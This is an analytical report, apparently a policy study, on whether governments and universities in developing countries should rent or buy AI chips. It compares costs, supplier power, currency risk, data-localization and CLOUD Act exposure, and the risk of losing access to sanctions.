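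Renting costs less for an occasional large training run. A team that needs 2,000 chips for six weeks would pay about $6 million at $3 an hour. Owning the same chips would cost $33 million a year on the worked example's figures, and they would be free for other work 88 percent of the time. Amazon sells prepaid blocks for such runs, lasting from one day to several weeks, which customers can book up to eight weeks ahead, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. The Brazilian university's job would cost about $193,000 at the October rate, which is double the price in the example but still less than a fifth of the yearly cost of owning.

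The case for owning is stronger if a country has many large training projects that can take turns on the cluster. On Isambard-AI, one team has used more than half a million chip-hours to build models for British languages such as Welsh. A company working on dementia received a million, which is about 2 percent of what the machine can supply in a year. To keep the machine busy, the operator needs dozens of projects that size or hundreds of smaller ones. Britain has enough of them, but a country with three or four serious AI research groups probably doesn't.

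Teaching needs many chips at once for very few hours. In the courses that *GPU Programming for AI Workflow Development on AWS SageMaker* (2025) describes, each student used rented machines for 40 to 45 hours a semester, which cost $50 to $60. A university with 100 such students in each of two semesters would pay at most $12,000 a year. If it instead bought 30 chips so that 30 students could work at once, those chips would be busy for about 3 percent of the year.

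Cheap hardware is the exception. *Cost-effective Deep Learning Infrastructure with NVIDIA GPU* (2025) describes a teaching cluster in Nepal built from four gaming cards. Electricity costs 5,760 rupees a month, compared with 29,640 to rent a data-centre chip for similar use. This understates the cost of owning because it omits the cards' purchase price and staff costs. Four cards with 4 gigabytes of memory each are also less useful than one chip with 16, because a large model has to be split among them. But students can learn the basics on the cards and keep working when the internet connection fails.

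### The cost of waiting for delivery

A customer who finds an available chip in the cloud can start within minutes, whereas a buyer waits for servers and often for a building. Viperatech's *Supermicro Nvidia H200 SYS-821GE-TNHR(8U X13 8GPU) AI Server Bundle*, a seller's page, lists lead times of 8 to 14 weeks for standard B200 and B300 servers and more than 20 weeks for custom ones. Large orders take longer, with a wait of 12 to 15 months for 1,000 GPUs according to CFi.CN's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a June report on a Chinese financial site. Isambard-AI took about 12 months to build from an empty site and another two to test, according to a presentation from the University of Surrey (2026), which describes this as extremely rapid. Elon Musk's xAI built a much larger cluster in 122 days, but few governments can build that quickly.

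Waiting for delivery costs the buyer money in two ways. First, if the buyer pays in full when ordering and the chips arrive a year later, a year's interest raises the worked example's break-even from 63 to 67 percent at 8 percent interest, and from 76 to 87 percent at 18 percent. Paying on delivery avoids this, if the seller agrees. Second, if newer models will make the chips uneconomic on a fixed date, a year's delay leaves four useful years instead of five. That alone raises the break-even to 73 percent at 8 percent interest and 86 percent at 18 percent.

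Local buyers in the five countries that need a licence also have to wait for BIS to decide. In Southeast Asia the wait now has no clear end, because Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four countries there, according to a report carried by EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Renters can face waits too. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU, and half of the providers it asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none. In early November only 15 percent of the B200 offers in Sarı's index were marked available. Most large specialist clouds also prefer contracts of at least a year, so an institution that rents to cover a six-month wait for its own cluster may have to pay for a full year.

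## Who has power over the price?

A renter is exposed to the cloud company's prices for as long as it rents, while an owner is exposed to Nvidia's prices when it buys chips and when it replaces them. American sellers are in a strong position either way. The best evidence that customers can pay less is that specialist cloud companies rented out H100s in September 2026 for about a third of what hyperscalers charged.

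### How concentrated the cloud market is

Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon received 26 percent of that, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), which uses data from Synergy Research Group. Their combined share of 61 percent was slightly below the 63 percent that Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* reported a year earlier. A buyer who needs chips inside one country may have far less choice than these worldwide shares suggest.

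High market shares alone don't prove that prices are too high, but Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), also looked at profits. Its *Summary of final decision* (2025) concludes that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for rented infrastructure and had for years earned returns well above what investors require (the cost of capital). In a competitive market, cheaper rivals would normally erode such profits. The CMA did not measure an overcharge, but it calculated that if prices were 5 percent too high, British customers would pay about £500 million extra a year.

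Most of this evidence concerns ordinary cloud services. The CMA considered AI chips separately. It found that few customers, mainly developers of AI models, rented them, and that AI had not yet changed competition much. Its decision therefore doesn't show that AI chip rents are too high.

Scarcity probably explains more of the rise in rents during 2026 than concentration does, because smaller cloud companies raised their prices too. But scarcity also gives sellers power. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that all three big clouds were short of capacity in the third quarter. A company that can't serve everyone can choose its customers, and a large developer offering a three-year contract is more attractive than a university that wants 64 chips for three weeks.

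A regional discount can disappear within months. In mid-2026, Amazon charged less for short prepaid reservations of H100s in São Paulo than in most American regions. By October it had raised the price by 26 percent in São Paulo and 15 percent in those American regions, which made the prices equal.

### Why few customers switch

The CMA found that fewer than 1 percent of customers change cloud companies in a year. One reason is egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud. According to a critic quoted in TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft*, the research firm Gartner says these fees make up 10 to 15 percent of most customers' bills.

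The fee for moving AI work to another provider depends on how much data the customer stores. At an assumed 5 cents a gigabyte, the Brazilian university would pay $7 to move its 140-gigabyte model, while a hospital network would pay $50,000 to move a million gigabytes of scans.

Rewriting software can cost much more. The university rents plain chips, so its program should run on another company's H100s with small changes. A ministry that has built its records system around Amazon's own database and login services would have to rebuild those parts and learn another company's tools. Software tuned for Google's or Amazon's own AI chips is also harder to move.

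Microsoft has a further advantage because many governments depend on its office and server software. The CMA found that Amazon and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for this software than Microsoft charges its own cloud customers. *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* (Adshead, 2026) reports that the Open Cloud Coalition, a lobby group whose members include Google, puts the cost to Britain's public sector at £60 million a year. Google competes with Microsoft for these customers, so the estimate needs some caution.

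Under a minimum-spend contract, a customer promises to spend at least a certain amount in return for a discount. The CMA decided that these contracts did not harm competition, because rivals could profitably make competing offers. The contracts can still be a bad deal for an individual customer. If a ministry commits to pay $8 million for services with a list price of $10 million, then uses less than 80 percent of them, it pays more than it would have at list price.

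### When the currency falls by 30 percent

Cloud companies usually set prices in dollars, even when they bill in local currency. Suppose the Brazilian real starts at 5 to the dollar and loses 30 percent of its dollar value. A dollar then costs 7.14 reais, so computing priced in dollars costs 43 percent more in reais. A university with a fixed budget in reais can rent only 70 percent as much computing as before.

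The table compares the yearly cost of 64 chips, using the earlier example of a $50,000 chip that lasts five years and rents for $3 an hour. It assumes that the university uses the chips all year and that maintenance is the only running cost that changes with the dollar's exchange rate.

| How the university gets 64 chips | Yearly cost before the fall | Yearly cost after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
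| Rents on a dollar contract | R$8.4 million | R$12.0 million | 43% |
| Buys with a dollar loan at 8% | R$5.3 million | R$7.2 million | 36% |
| Buys with a loan in reais at 18% | R$6.4 million | R$6.6 million | 3% |

Owning the chips protects against a falling currency only if the debt isn't in dollars. The loan in reais costs about R$1.1 million a year more at first, partly because lenders in Brazil expect the currency to lose value, so the university is in effect paying for insurance. That protection lasts only as long as the chips do, since replacing all 64 at the same dollar price would cost R$22.9 million instead of R$16 million.

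### Nvidia's power over buyers

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI compute. It reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, 110 percent more than a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8 percent, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If a $30,000 chip earned that margin, it would cost Nvidia about $7,600 to supply. Nvidia also has to pay for research out of the difference, but it clearly has room to cut prices and little need to.

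Renters pay this margin too, because cloud companies have to recover what they spend on chips. Renting Google's or Amazon's own chips avoids some of it, though neither company has to pass on the saving.

Software helps Nvidia keep its customers. Many AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which works only with Nvidia's chips. Common tools such as PyTorch also run on other chips, so a university that adapts a popular model may have little to rewrite, while a laboratory with years of its own CUDA code has much more. Owners, like renters, can therefore face switching costs, but mostly when they buy new chips.

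Supply is another source of power. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre sales that quarter, or 56 percent, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to other customers almost tripled in a year, but those customers include large American companies such as CoreWeave, and a public university may still be far down the waiting list.

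Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing from other companies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. That should help it deliver, but may leave less for its competitors.

Memory can limit supply even when factories can make enough processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Google's and AMD's chips need it too, so a buyer can't avoid a memory shortage by choosing them over Nvidia's. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent next quarter, which means its costs will rise relative to its prices, and memory may be one reason.

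### Which risks come back, and when

| Risk | On-demand renter | Renter with a three-year reservation | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rents or chip prices | At any time | At renewal | At replacement |
| Weaker local currency | With every bill | With every bill | In maintenance, any dollar loan payments, and at replacement |
| Dearer electricity | When the cloud company raises its prices | At renewal | With every electricity bill |
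| Shortage of chips | Whenever it needs some | At renewal or when it needs more | At replacement or when it needs more |
| Cost of switching | When it changes cloud company | When it changes cloud company | When it changes chip maker |

A three-year reservation fixes the dollar price for three years, while a purchase fixes it for five if the chips last that long. If new chips are scarce or expensive when the five years are up, an owner, unlike a renter, can keep running the old ones for another year. It could also replace a fifth of its cluster every year to avoid having to buy everything at a bad time. Staggered replacement suits inference and small jobs better than large training runs, which work best on identical chips.

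### What the competition authorities have done

In July 2025, the CMA's inquiry group recommended that the regulator consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose binding rules on each company. In March 2026, the CMA's board accepted voluntary changes instead.

According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), Amazon and Microsoft agreed to charge British customers who switch no egress fees for at least 180 days, even if they move only one service. The free period was previously 90 days at Amazon and 60 at Microsoft. Both companies also agreed to lower their charges for customers who use several clouds at once. They made these changes voluntarily, but agreed to write the new terms into British customers' contracts, which gives those customers contractual rights.

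Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, called the decision "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" in The Stack's *AWS Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October both companies had dropped the fees and connected their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins and move systems across clouds. It plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation.

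The CMA is being tougher on Microsoft's business software, where it found no material progress on licensing. Its *Proposed decision* (2026) would give Microsoft strategic market status for that software. A final decision is due by 13 February 2027.

The EU has gone further on switching charges through its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. As adopted, the law limits these charges to the cloud company's costs and bans them from 12 January 2027. Cloud companies may still charge at cost for data transfers when a customer uses two clouds side by side. The European Commission is also investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, and aimed to finish within 12 months, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*.

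These measures have made it cheaper for customers in Britain and the EU to leave a cloud company, but there is no evidence yet that they have lowered the price of computing itself. The CMA said in March that their effect on customers' choice "remains to be seen".

### Can developing countries do the same?

The CMA notes that Brazil's competition authority, CADE, has opened an inquiry into Microsoft's conduct in corporate software and cloud computing. Many other developing countries have competition laws, but ordinary competition law usually requires an authority to prove an abuse in a particular case, which can take years. Powers to set rules for one company in advance, and general bans on switching charges, appear to be much rarer outside Europe.

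A country's bargaining power also depends on the size of its market. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, so Amazon and Microsoft had good reason to cooperate with the UK competition regulator, the CMA. A small country has less business to offer, and may worry that a cloud company will cancel plans to build data centres there.

Amazon offers free switching worldwide, but the 180-day period is for British customers, and Microsoft's at-cost transfers between clouds cover only Britain and the EU. A Kenyan ministry has no right to either, but it could ask for the same terms in its next tender at almost no cost. Amazon already has a standard British contract addendum that the ministry could copy.

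### Smaller cloud companies

Specialist cloud companies offer the clearest savings. Hyperscalers charge more partly because they offer better support and a wider range of services, so market power doesn't explain the whole difference in price. But a customer who only needs the chips can save a lot by renting from a specialist.

Some of the specialists may not last, so paying them years in advance is risky. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many of the newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

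Local companies can also take business from hyperscalers. India's public translation platform, Bhashini, moved from foreign hyperscalers to the Indian company Yotta in February 2026, and its performance improved by about 40 percent, according to Computer Weekly's *AI’s next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley*. The article, which was written by the head of an AI infrastructure company in Abu Dhabi, gives no prices, but the move shows that a large public service can switch. Cassava Technologies, which is installing 12,000 Nvidia GPUs across five African countries, could give customers there a similar alternative, though both it and Yotta still have to buy from Nvidia.

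### Joint purchasing

Several countries could combine their orders and ask for a discount. The order's share of the seller's sales matters more than its total value. If ten countries each spent $100 million on 2,000 chips, their joint order of $1 billion would equal less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in one quarter. The same order would matter much more to a company the size of CoreWeave, which has 2 percent of the cloud market and takes in about $3.4 billion a quarter. Joint purchasing of AI compute has not yet been shown to lower prices, and the countries would have to agree on where to put the chips and who uses them first.

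### Other chips and Chinese suppliers

Google's cloud revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, helped by demand for its own AI chips. AMD's chips already run large public supercomputers such as LUMI in Finland. Google's and AMD's chips give buyers an alternative to Nvidia, but Nvidia's margin of almost 75 percent suggests they have not yet forced it to cut prices much. A customer that moves to Google's chips may find it harder to leave Google.

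Chinese cloud companies can compete in some places. Alibaba has 4 percent of the world market and Huawei about 1 percent. In countries such as Kenya and Chile, both American and Chinese companies already operate data centres, so a government there could invite both to bid. Chinese chips are a weaker alternative for now, because Huawei's output is much smaller than Nvidia's. As with joint purchasing, competition from Chinese companies could plausibly lower prices, but there is no good evidence that it does.

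### A small cluster as a bargaining threat

A customer that can build its own cluster has less reason to accept a high rent. At 8 percent interest, owning a B200 costs less than half as much per hour as renting one from Amazon on a three-year commitment. A ministry with a site, electricity, engineers and a supplier could reasonably refuse to pay much more than the cost of owning the chips plus the cost of waiting for delivery.

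A small cluster could pay for itself in this way even if nobody used it. The 64-chip cluster in the worked example costs about $1.06 million a year, so a ministry that spends $20 million a year on rented chips would need a discount of just over 5 percent to cover it. But at $3 an hour, $20 million rents about 760 chips all year, which 64 chips can't replace. The cluster would mainly show that the ministry has people who could run a larger one.

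A ministry's threat to buy its own chips instead of renting is weakest during a shortage, when the cloud company can rent its chips to someone else. The threat is also weaker in Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries where local buyers need an American licence, because the cloud company knows the ministry may not get one.

Indonesia has come close to trying this approach. Domino Theory reports that Indosat, a telecoms company partly owned by the government, has worked with Google on a sovereign cloud service while building its own service on Nvidia chips. Indosat can compare the two routes from experience, but it is not known whether this got it a better price from Google or Nvidia.

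## Do data-localization laws require a country to own its compute?

Most data-localization laws don't require a country to own its compute. They control where organisations store or process data, or set conditions for sending it abroad, and an American cloud company with the right chips in the country can usually comply. If a law requires an operator beyond the reach of foreign governments, an American company can't comply, but a private domestic cloud company can. These laws give a government a reason to buy chips mainly when the data must stay in the country and no cloud company has AI chips there.

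### Four kinds of legal demand

The mildest laws require companies to keep a copy of their data in the country. India's accounting rules let a company keep its electronic accounts on a server abroad if it backs them up daily on a server in India. Vietnam's Decree 53 of 2022 applied a similar idea to online services. Vietnamese companies had to store certain user data in the country but could choose the form of storage, while foreign companies had to store it there only if the government ordered them to. Vietnam passed a new cybersecurity law in December 2025, so these terms may have changed.

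Stricter laws require the data itself to stay in the country. Indonesia's Government Regulation 71 of 2019 requires public bodies to manage, process and store their data in Indonesia. They may do so abroad if a government committee decides that the storage technology they need isn't available domestically. Private companies can generally use foreign sites, though banks have their own rules. Guidelines from Nigeria's technology agency, NITDA, require suppliers to host government data in the country unless they get express approval to host it elsewhere.

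India's central bank takes a middle position on payments. Since 2018, it has required payment companies to store their data only in India. They may process a payment abroad if they delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner. A bank could therefore screen payments for fraud on chips in Singapore, but it could hardly spend three weeks training a model there on the same records.

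Other laws let personal data leave the country under certain conditions. Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law allows transfers for listed purposes if they don't harm national security and include no more data than necessary. Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 allows them if a law, contract or certification binds the recipient to protect the data adequately, or on other grounds such as consent. Vietnam's data protection law, in force since January 2026, requires most senders to file an impact assessment within 60 days of the first transfer, but exempts employers that store their own staff's data in the cloud. India's 2023 law permits transfers unless the government restricts them, and rules from November 2025 also let the government specify data that the largest holders may not send abroad.

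The fourth demand concerns who controls the operator, and France is the clearest example. Article 31 of the 2024 SREN law covers particularly sensitive data held by central government bodies and public agencies. According to Richard's *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (2025), a report for the French Senate, a commercial cloud that hosts such data must be immune to non-European laws on data access. Cloud companies normally prove this with SecNumCloud, a certificate from the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. None of the Asian and African rules above requires such immunity.

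| Legal demand | Example | US company's region in the country | US company's region abroad | Domestically owned and run cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a copy at home | Indian company accounts | Complies | Complies if the customer keeps a copy at home | Complies |
| Process and store only at home | Indonesian public bodies | Complies if backups and support also stay in the country | Needs an exception | Complies |
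| Meet conditions before sending data abroad | Personal data in Saudi Arabia and Nigeria | Usually complies, but foreign support staff may count as a transfer | Complies if the customer meets the conditions | Complies |
| Use an operator immune to foreign law | Sensitive French state data | Does not comply | Does not comply | Complies if no foreign company controls the data |

Where support staff work matters because a cloud region's location doesn't determine who can log in to it. Amit Eyal Govrin, an analyst quoted in Anthony's *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (2026), gives the example of a German customer of Amazon's Frankfurt region. If the region fails at night, the engineer who gets the alert may be in Seattle or Hyderabad. A ministry that has to keep its data at home should therefore ask where the backups, activity logs and engineers are before it signs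 a cloud contract.

### Trade deals that limit localization

Washington has used trade talks to loosen these rules, and Indonesia is the best-documented case. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced that Indonesia would recognise the United States as a country that protects personal data adequately. A few months later, CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Google, complained in *Indonesia Barriers to U.S. Digital Service Suppliers* (2025) that localization and other restrictions put American companies at a disadvantage there.

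That recognition would remove a step for anyone who sends data to the United States. ABNR's *The Data Deal* explains that under Indonesia's 2022 data law, a sender can rely on the destination's level of protection if it is high enough. If it isn't, the sender needs binding safeguards such as a contract or, if there are none, the consent of the people the data is about.

The main text of the *Indonesia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026), signed in February 2026, commits Indonesia to ensure that data can move "across trusted borders" with appropriate protection. An annex promises legal certainty for transfers of personal data, according to *Between Strategic Opportunities and Economic Anxiety in the U.S. Indonesia Trade Deal*, a note by the law firm M&T Advisory. American payment networks could also operate without keeping financial data in Indonesia, according to BowerGroupAsia's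 *Indonesia and US Sign Trade Deal*.

The agreement's main text doesn't mention the rule that keeps public bodies' data in the country, but it would make it hard for Indonesia to copy France by requiring an Indonesian-controlled operator. Indonesia promises not to discriminate against American digital services, and not to create new barriers that treat American service suppliers worse than domestic ones. Such a requirement would seem to break both promises. Neither promise exempts government procurement, although a separate article on forced technology transfer and technology preferences does.

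Many Indonesians objected to the data clause. Oktafian's *Communications Ministry denies sharing citizens' data with US* (2026) reports that the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, told parliament in May that the government would not hand population data to Washington. That answers only part of the concern, since companies could still send personal data to the United States. Rianto's *Between Trade and Trust* recommends that Indonesia pause recognition of American standards and rely on contracts until its own data protection authority is working. According to Juwita's *New data rules could unlock cross-border data flows* (2026), the government had issued detailed data rules by September 2026, but the authority still needed the president's approval.

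The deal has probably not taken effect. It starts 90 days after both countries confirm they have finished their legal procedures, and Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still called it "proposed" in October. Either country can leave with 30 days' notice. Indonesian buyers now need a licence for AI chips, and the agreement lets the US consider Indonesia's cooperation on security when it applies export controls, so Indonesia has a reason to stay on good terms with the US.

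### How the CLOUD Act works

A company that keeps all its data in Jakarta can still be required to give it to an American court. In 2016, an appeals court ruled that American investigators could not use a warrant to get emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction wherever it is stored.

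Suppose American prosecutors investigating a bribery case want files that an Indonesian ministry keeps in an American company's data centers in Jakarta. They have to show that the law covers the company. The law applies to businesses that provide communication services, or computer storage or processing, to the public. That includes cloud companies that rent out chips, but not a ministry that runs machines only for itself.

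The company must also be subject to US jurisdiction. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a white paper on the act, a foreign cloud company with enough business in the United States can qualify, depending on how far it has aimed its services at American customers.

The company must also have "possession, custody, or control" of the files. According to Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*, this test replaced one based on where the data is stored. If an Indonesian subsidiary holds the data, a court asks whether the American parent actually controls it. American courts interpret the phrase differently, and LexBlog's *The CLOUD Act and the warrant canaries that sometimes live there* (2018) describes the federal appeals court that covers New York as having one of the broadest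 interpretations.

To get the contents of the files, prosecutors then apply to a judge for a warrant. They must show probable cause that a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it, and describe the data they want. They can't collect everything the ministry has stored and look through it later. The standard is lower for some other records, such as billing details. Justice Department policy is to ask an organisation for its data before going to its cloud company, if that is practical and won't harm the investigation. A judge can forbid the cloud company from telling the ministry about the warrant, generally for up to a year.

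The company can challenge the warrant, but its grounds depend partly on whether the country has an executive agreement with the United States. The act lets the United States sign these agreements with countries that meet standards on privacy and the rule of law. Each side removes legal barriers that would stop companies from answering the other's orders in serious criminal cases. Britain and Australia were the first to sign. If a country has an agreement, a cloud company can ask the court to cancel or narrow a warrant. The court must find that the customer is not American and doesn't live in the United States, that disclosure would risk breaking that country's law, and that the interests of justice favour the change.

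Without an agreement, the company can still argue that the warrant conflicts with Indonesian law. The court would weigh the two countries' interests under older principles of comity, or courtesy between countries. The prosecutors could also narrow the request or ask the Indonesian government for help under a legal assistance treaty, if there is one.

Ownership makes its main legal difference when American investigators want the data. If an Indonesian ministry runs its own cluster and no American company controls the data, an American judge usually has nobody to order to hand it over. Investigators have to ask Indonesia, whose authorities review the request under their own law, which can take many months. The protection weakens if the ministry hires an American contractor with full access to run the cluster.

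Other governments claim similar powers. The Justice Department lists Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Peru among countries that can compel companies to produce data stored abroad. Richard says China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese companies to assist its intelligence services inside and outside China. Renting from a Chinese company instead of a US one would therefore still leave a country's data open to a foreign government's demands.

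### Surveillance for foreign intelligence

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies compel American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States for intelligence. A special court approves the general procedures each year, but the agencies don't need a warrant for each person. Richard notes that the law can apply to servers outside the United States. Congress was debating it again in May 2026.

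For a foreign ministry or a central bank, FISA is probably a bigger worry than the CLOUD Act, because the agencies don't have to suspect anyone of a crime. Ownership offers some protection against FISA too, since an agency can't compel an American cloud company to hand over data it doesn't have.

But the United States also gathers intelligence abroad under Executive Order 12333, including by electronic surveillance and bulk collection, without needing a cloud company's help. A poorly secured state-owned cluster may be easier to break into than a hyperscaler's data centre. Amazon's representative in France argued that customers get better security in its cloud than they could achieve alone. Amazon benefits from that argument, but it is plausible for a ministry with two or three engineers.

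### What the cloud companies told French legislators

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's legal director, to guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without French consent. Carniaux said he could not, but added that such a transfer had never happened, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. Heise's *Not sovereign* reports that he said Microsoft could refuse formally unfounded requests but had to comply with valid ones.

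Microsoft, Google and Amazon faced similar questions in the lower house in May 2026, again under oath. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records their answers:

| Company | Disclosures to US authorities | Other points |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | None involving European public bodies; one involving a private company in three years | Promises in its contracts to challenge requests in court |
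| Google | Publishes FISA requests only in broad bands, such as 0 to 500 | Receives nearly 15,000 requests a year in France and answers about 80 percent |
| Amazon | None involving companies or governments outside the United States | Says its server design prevents staff from reading customers' data |

The head of Microsoft France, Corine de Bilbao, did not answer yes or no when legislators asked whether Microsoft would have to hand over data after losing every appeal. She said legal and technical obstacles made disclosure almost impossible, and that Microsoft had once won a case over a FISA order. Google's representative said the company obeys judges wherever it operates. The committee's chair, Philippe Latombe, questioned how companies could publish exact counts of requests when some are secret.

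The figures suggest that criminal investigators rarely obtain a foreign organisation's data this way. They are much weaker evidence about intelligence collection. They also come from companies with a strong commercial reason to reassure Europeans, and only Amazon's figure clearly covers ministries in developing countries. A government deciding where to put tax records should treat American access as unlikely in any one year but legally possible.

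### What encryption protects

If a customer encrypts its files and keeps the only key, the cloud company can hand over only unreadable data. The CLOUD Act gives investigators no new power to make the company decrypt it. Encryption works well for storage and backups. Richard reports that ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, still considers it insufficient, mainly because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud too. A ministry can avoid that problem by keeping the keys on its own premises.

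Data is harder to protect when a model has to use it, because chips ordinarily work on decrypted data. The key then has to go to the rented machine, and someone with enough control over that machine could copy the decrypted data from its memory. Existing methods for computing directly on encrypted data are far too slow to train a large language model.

Confidential computing narrows the gap. The processor creates an isolated area that the cloud company's software can't read, and encrypts what leaves it. The customer's computer sends the decryption key only after the processor provides a signed report showing that it has loaded the approved software. Nvidia has supported this since the H100. Microsoft told the French legislators that it can't hand over data protected this way when the customer holds the key.

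The customer still has to trust the chip makers, most of them American, which sign the reports and supply the updates. It also has to trust whoever guards the building. In 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from several such processors by attaching a cheap device to the memory. The attack requires physical access, which a cloud company has. The method also does not protect answers that the customer's own program sends to an unencrypted log.

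Confidential computing lowers the chance that anyone reads the data, but it doesn't necessarily satisfy a data-localization law. Indonesia's rule for public bodies concerns where they process data, so a ministry that used a chip in Singapore would need an exception even if nobody else could read the data.

### A health ministry with no AI chips nearby

Suppose a health ministry wants to adapt a 70-billion-parameter model to its doctors' notes. The country has a law like Indonesia's. It has no cloud region with AI chips, which is true of most countries in the Oxford census. The full job needs 64 H100s for three weeks, as in the Brazilian university's case.

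The ministry could ask for permission to train abroad. Indonesia's exception applies when the country lacks the storage technology, and this country may have plenty of storage, so officials would have to read the exception broadly. With permission, the ministry could remove names and addresses, rent chips that support confidential computing, keep the encryption keys in the country, and delete everything from the cloud after downloading the weights. Renting the chips would cost about $97,000 at $3 an hour. Some risk would remain, because free text can identify a patient with a rare disease even without a name. A model can also memorise parts of its training data, so the ministry should protect the weights as carefully as the patient records.

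Using the finished model is legally harder than training it, because the model has to read a patient's current record each time a doctor asks about that patient. If the model ran abroad, the ministry would be exporting identifiable data every day and would need a permanent exception to the data-localization law.

A single server with eight H100s, kept in the country, could solve this for a purchase price of perhaps $400,000. On the earlier assumptions, with 8 percent interest and one engineer paid $50,000 a year, owning and running it would cost about $175,000 a year. Its 640 gigabytes of memory could hold the model and serve a moderate number of doctors. Adjusting all 70 billion weights by the usual method would need about 1,100 gigabytes, but the ministry could train a small set of added weights instead. Even if that took as many chip-hours as the full job, the server would finish in 24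 weeks.

So the ministry doesn't need a national cluster to comply. It could buy one server and either do all the work on it slowly, or train the model abroad once and use the server only to answer questions. It could also comply without public ownership by paying a local telecoms company to buy and run the server. France made a similar choice on a larger scale when its Health Data Hub, which gives researchers access to medical data, picked the French cloud company Scaleway by tender, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 32* (2026).

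### What localization costs

Keeping data in the country can cost nothing extra if a cloud company already has chips there. In October, for example, Amazon charged the same price for H100 reservations in every country where it offered them. Keeping data in the country costs more when a law excludes the only companies with chips there, or when no company has any there.

France offers the best figures on the first situation. Services with the SecNumCloud certificate cost 25 to 40 percent more than the same provider's uncertified ones, according to national audit office findings cited in Richard's report. Some of that pays for better security, and the figure covers cloud services generally, so the premium for AI chips could be different. If the same premium applied to the $3 rent in the earlier example, the price would rise to $3.75–$4.20, and owning would break even at 45 to 50 percent utilisation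 instead of 63 percent. A rule about who controls the operator can therefore strengthen the financial case for owning chips without requiring a country to own them.

Because of these costs, French senators limited a bill that would have extended the immunity requirement to all public data. Their law committee confined it to sensitive data, exempted towns with fewer than 30,000 people and postponed the start to 2030. The committee also worried that a blanket rule would breach trade commitments by discriminating against foreign suppliers. France's competition authority warned that the cost of certification could keep new European cloud companies out of the market. A developing country has fewer domestic cloud companies, so a broad rule could leave its public bodies with a single supplier.

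## How can access be cut off, and how much does ownership protect?

A renter can lose all its AI compute within hours if sanctions or an export ban cut off its access. An owner facing the same restrictions would probably still have 80 to 93 percent of its chips working three years later, but could not easily get spare parts, support or newer chips. Ownership protects much less against fires, power failures and attacks. A country with a single domestic site may be more exposed to these than a customer of a large cloud company.

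### Who decides, and how much warning customers get

| Cause | Who decides | Usual notice | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | A government, then the provider, which decides how broadly to apply them | None to about three months | Seek an exemption, or sue the provider |
| Changed export rule | The US Commerce Department | None to about four months | Apply for a licence, or challenge the rule in a US court |
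| Provider's own decision | The provider | Often none | Appeal to the provider, or sue under the contract |
| Contract dispute | Either side, then a court or arbitrator | Whatever the contract says | Ask a court for an urgent order |
| Technical failure | Nobody | None | Switch to another site; claim a credit on the bill |
| Damage to cables or buildings | Nobody, or an attacker | None | Restore backups somewhere else |

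The evidence on notice periods comes from a handful of cases. The January 2025 export rule gave exporters four months to comply, while BIS released the November 2026 rule three days before it took effect. Morrison Foerster notes that the later rule gave a further 30 days only to certain shipments already in transit. A provider can't keep a contractual promise of more notice if the law forbids it.

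### Three sanctions cases

On 6 February 2025, President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. Americans who provide services to a sanctioned person risk up to 20 years in prison or a $1 million fine. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider, as Justice Info recounts in *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

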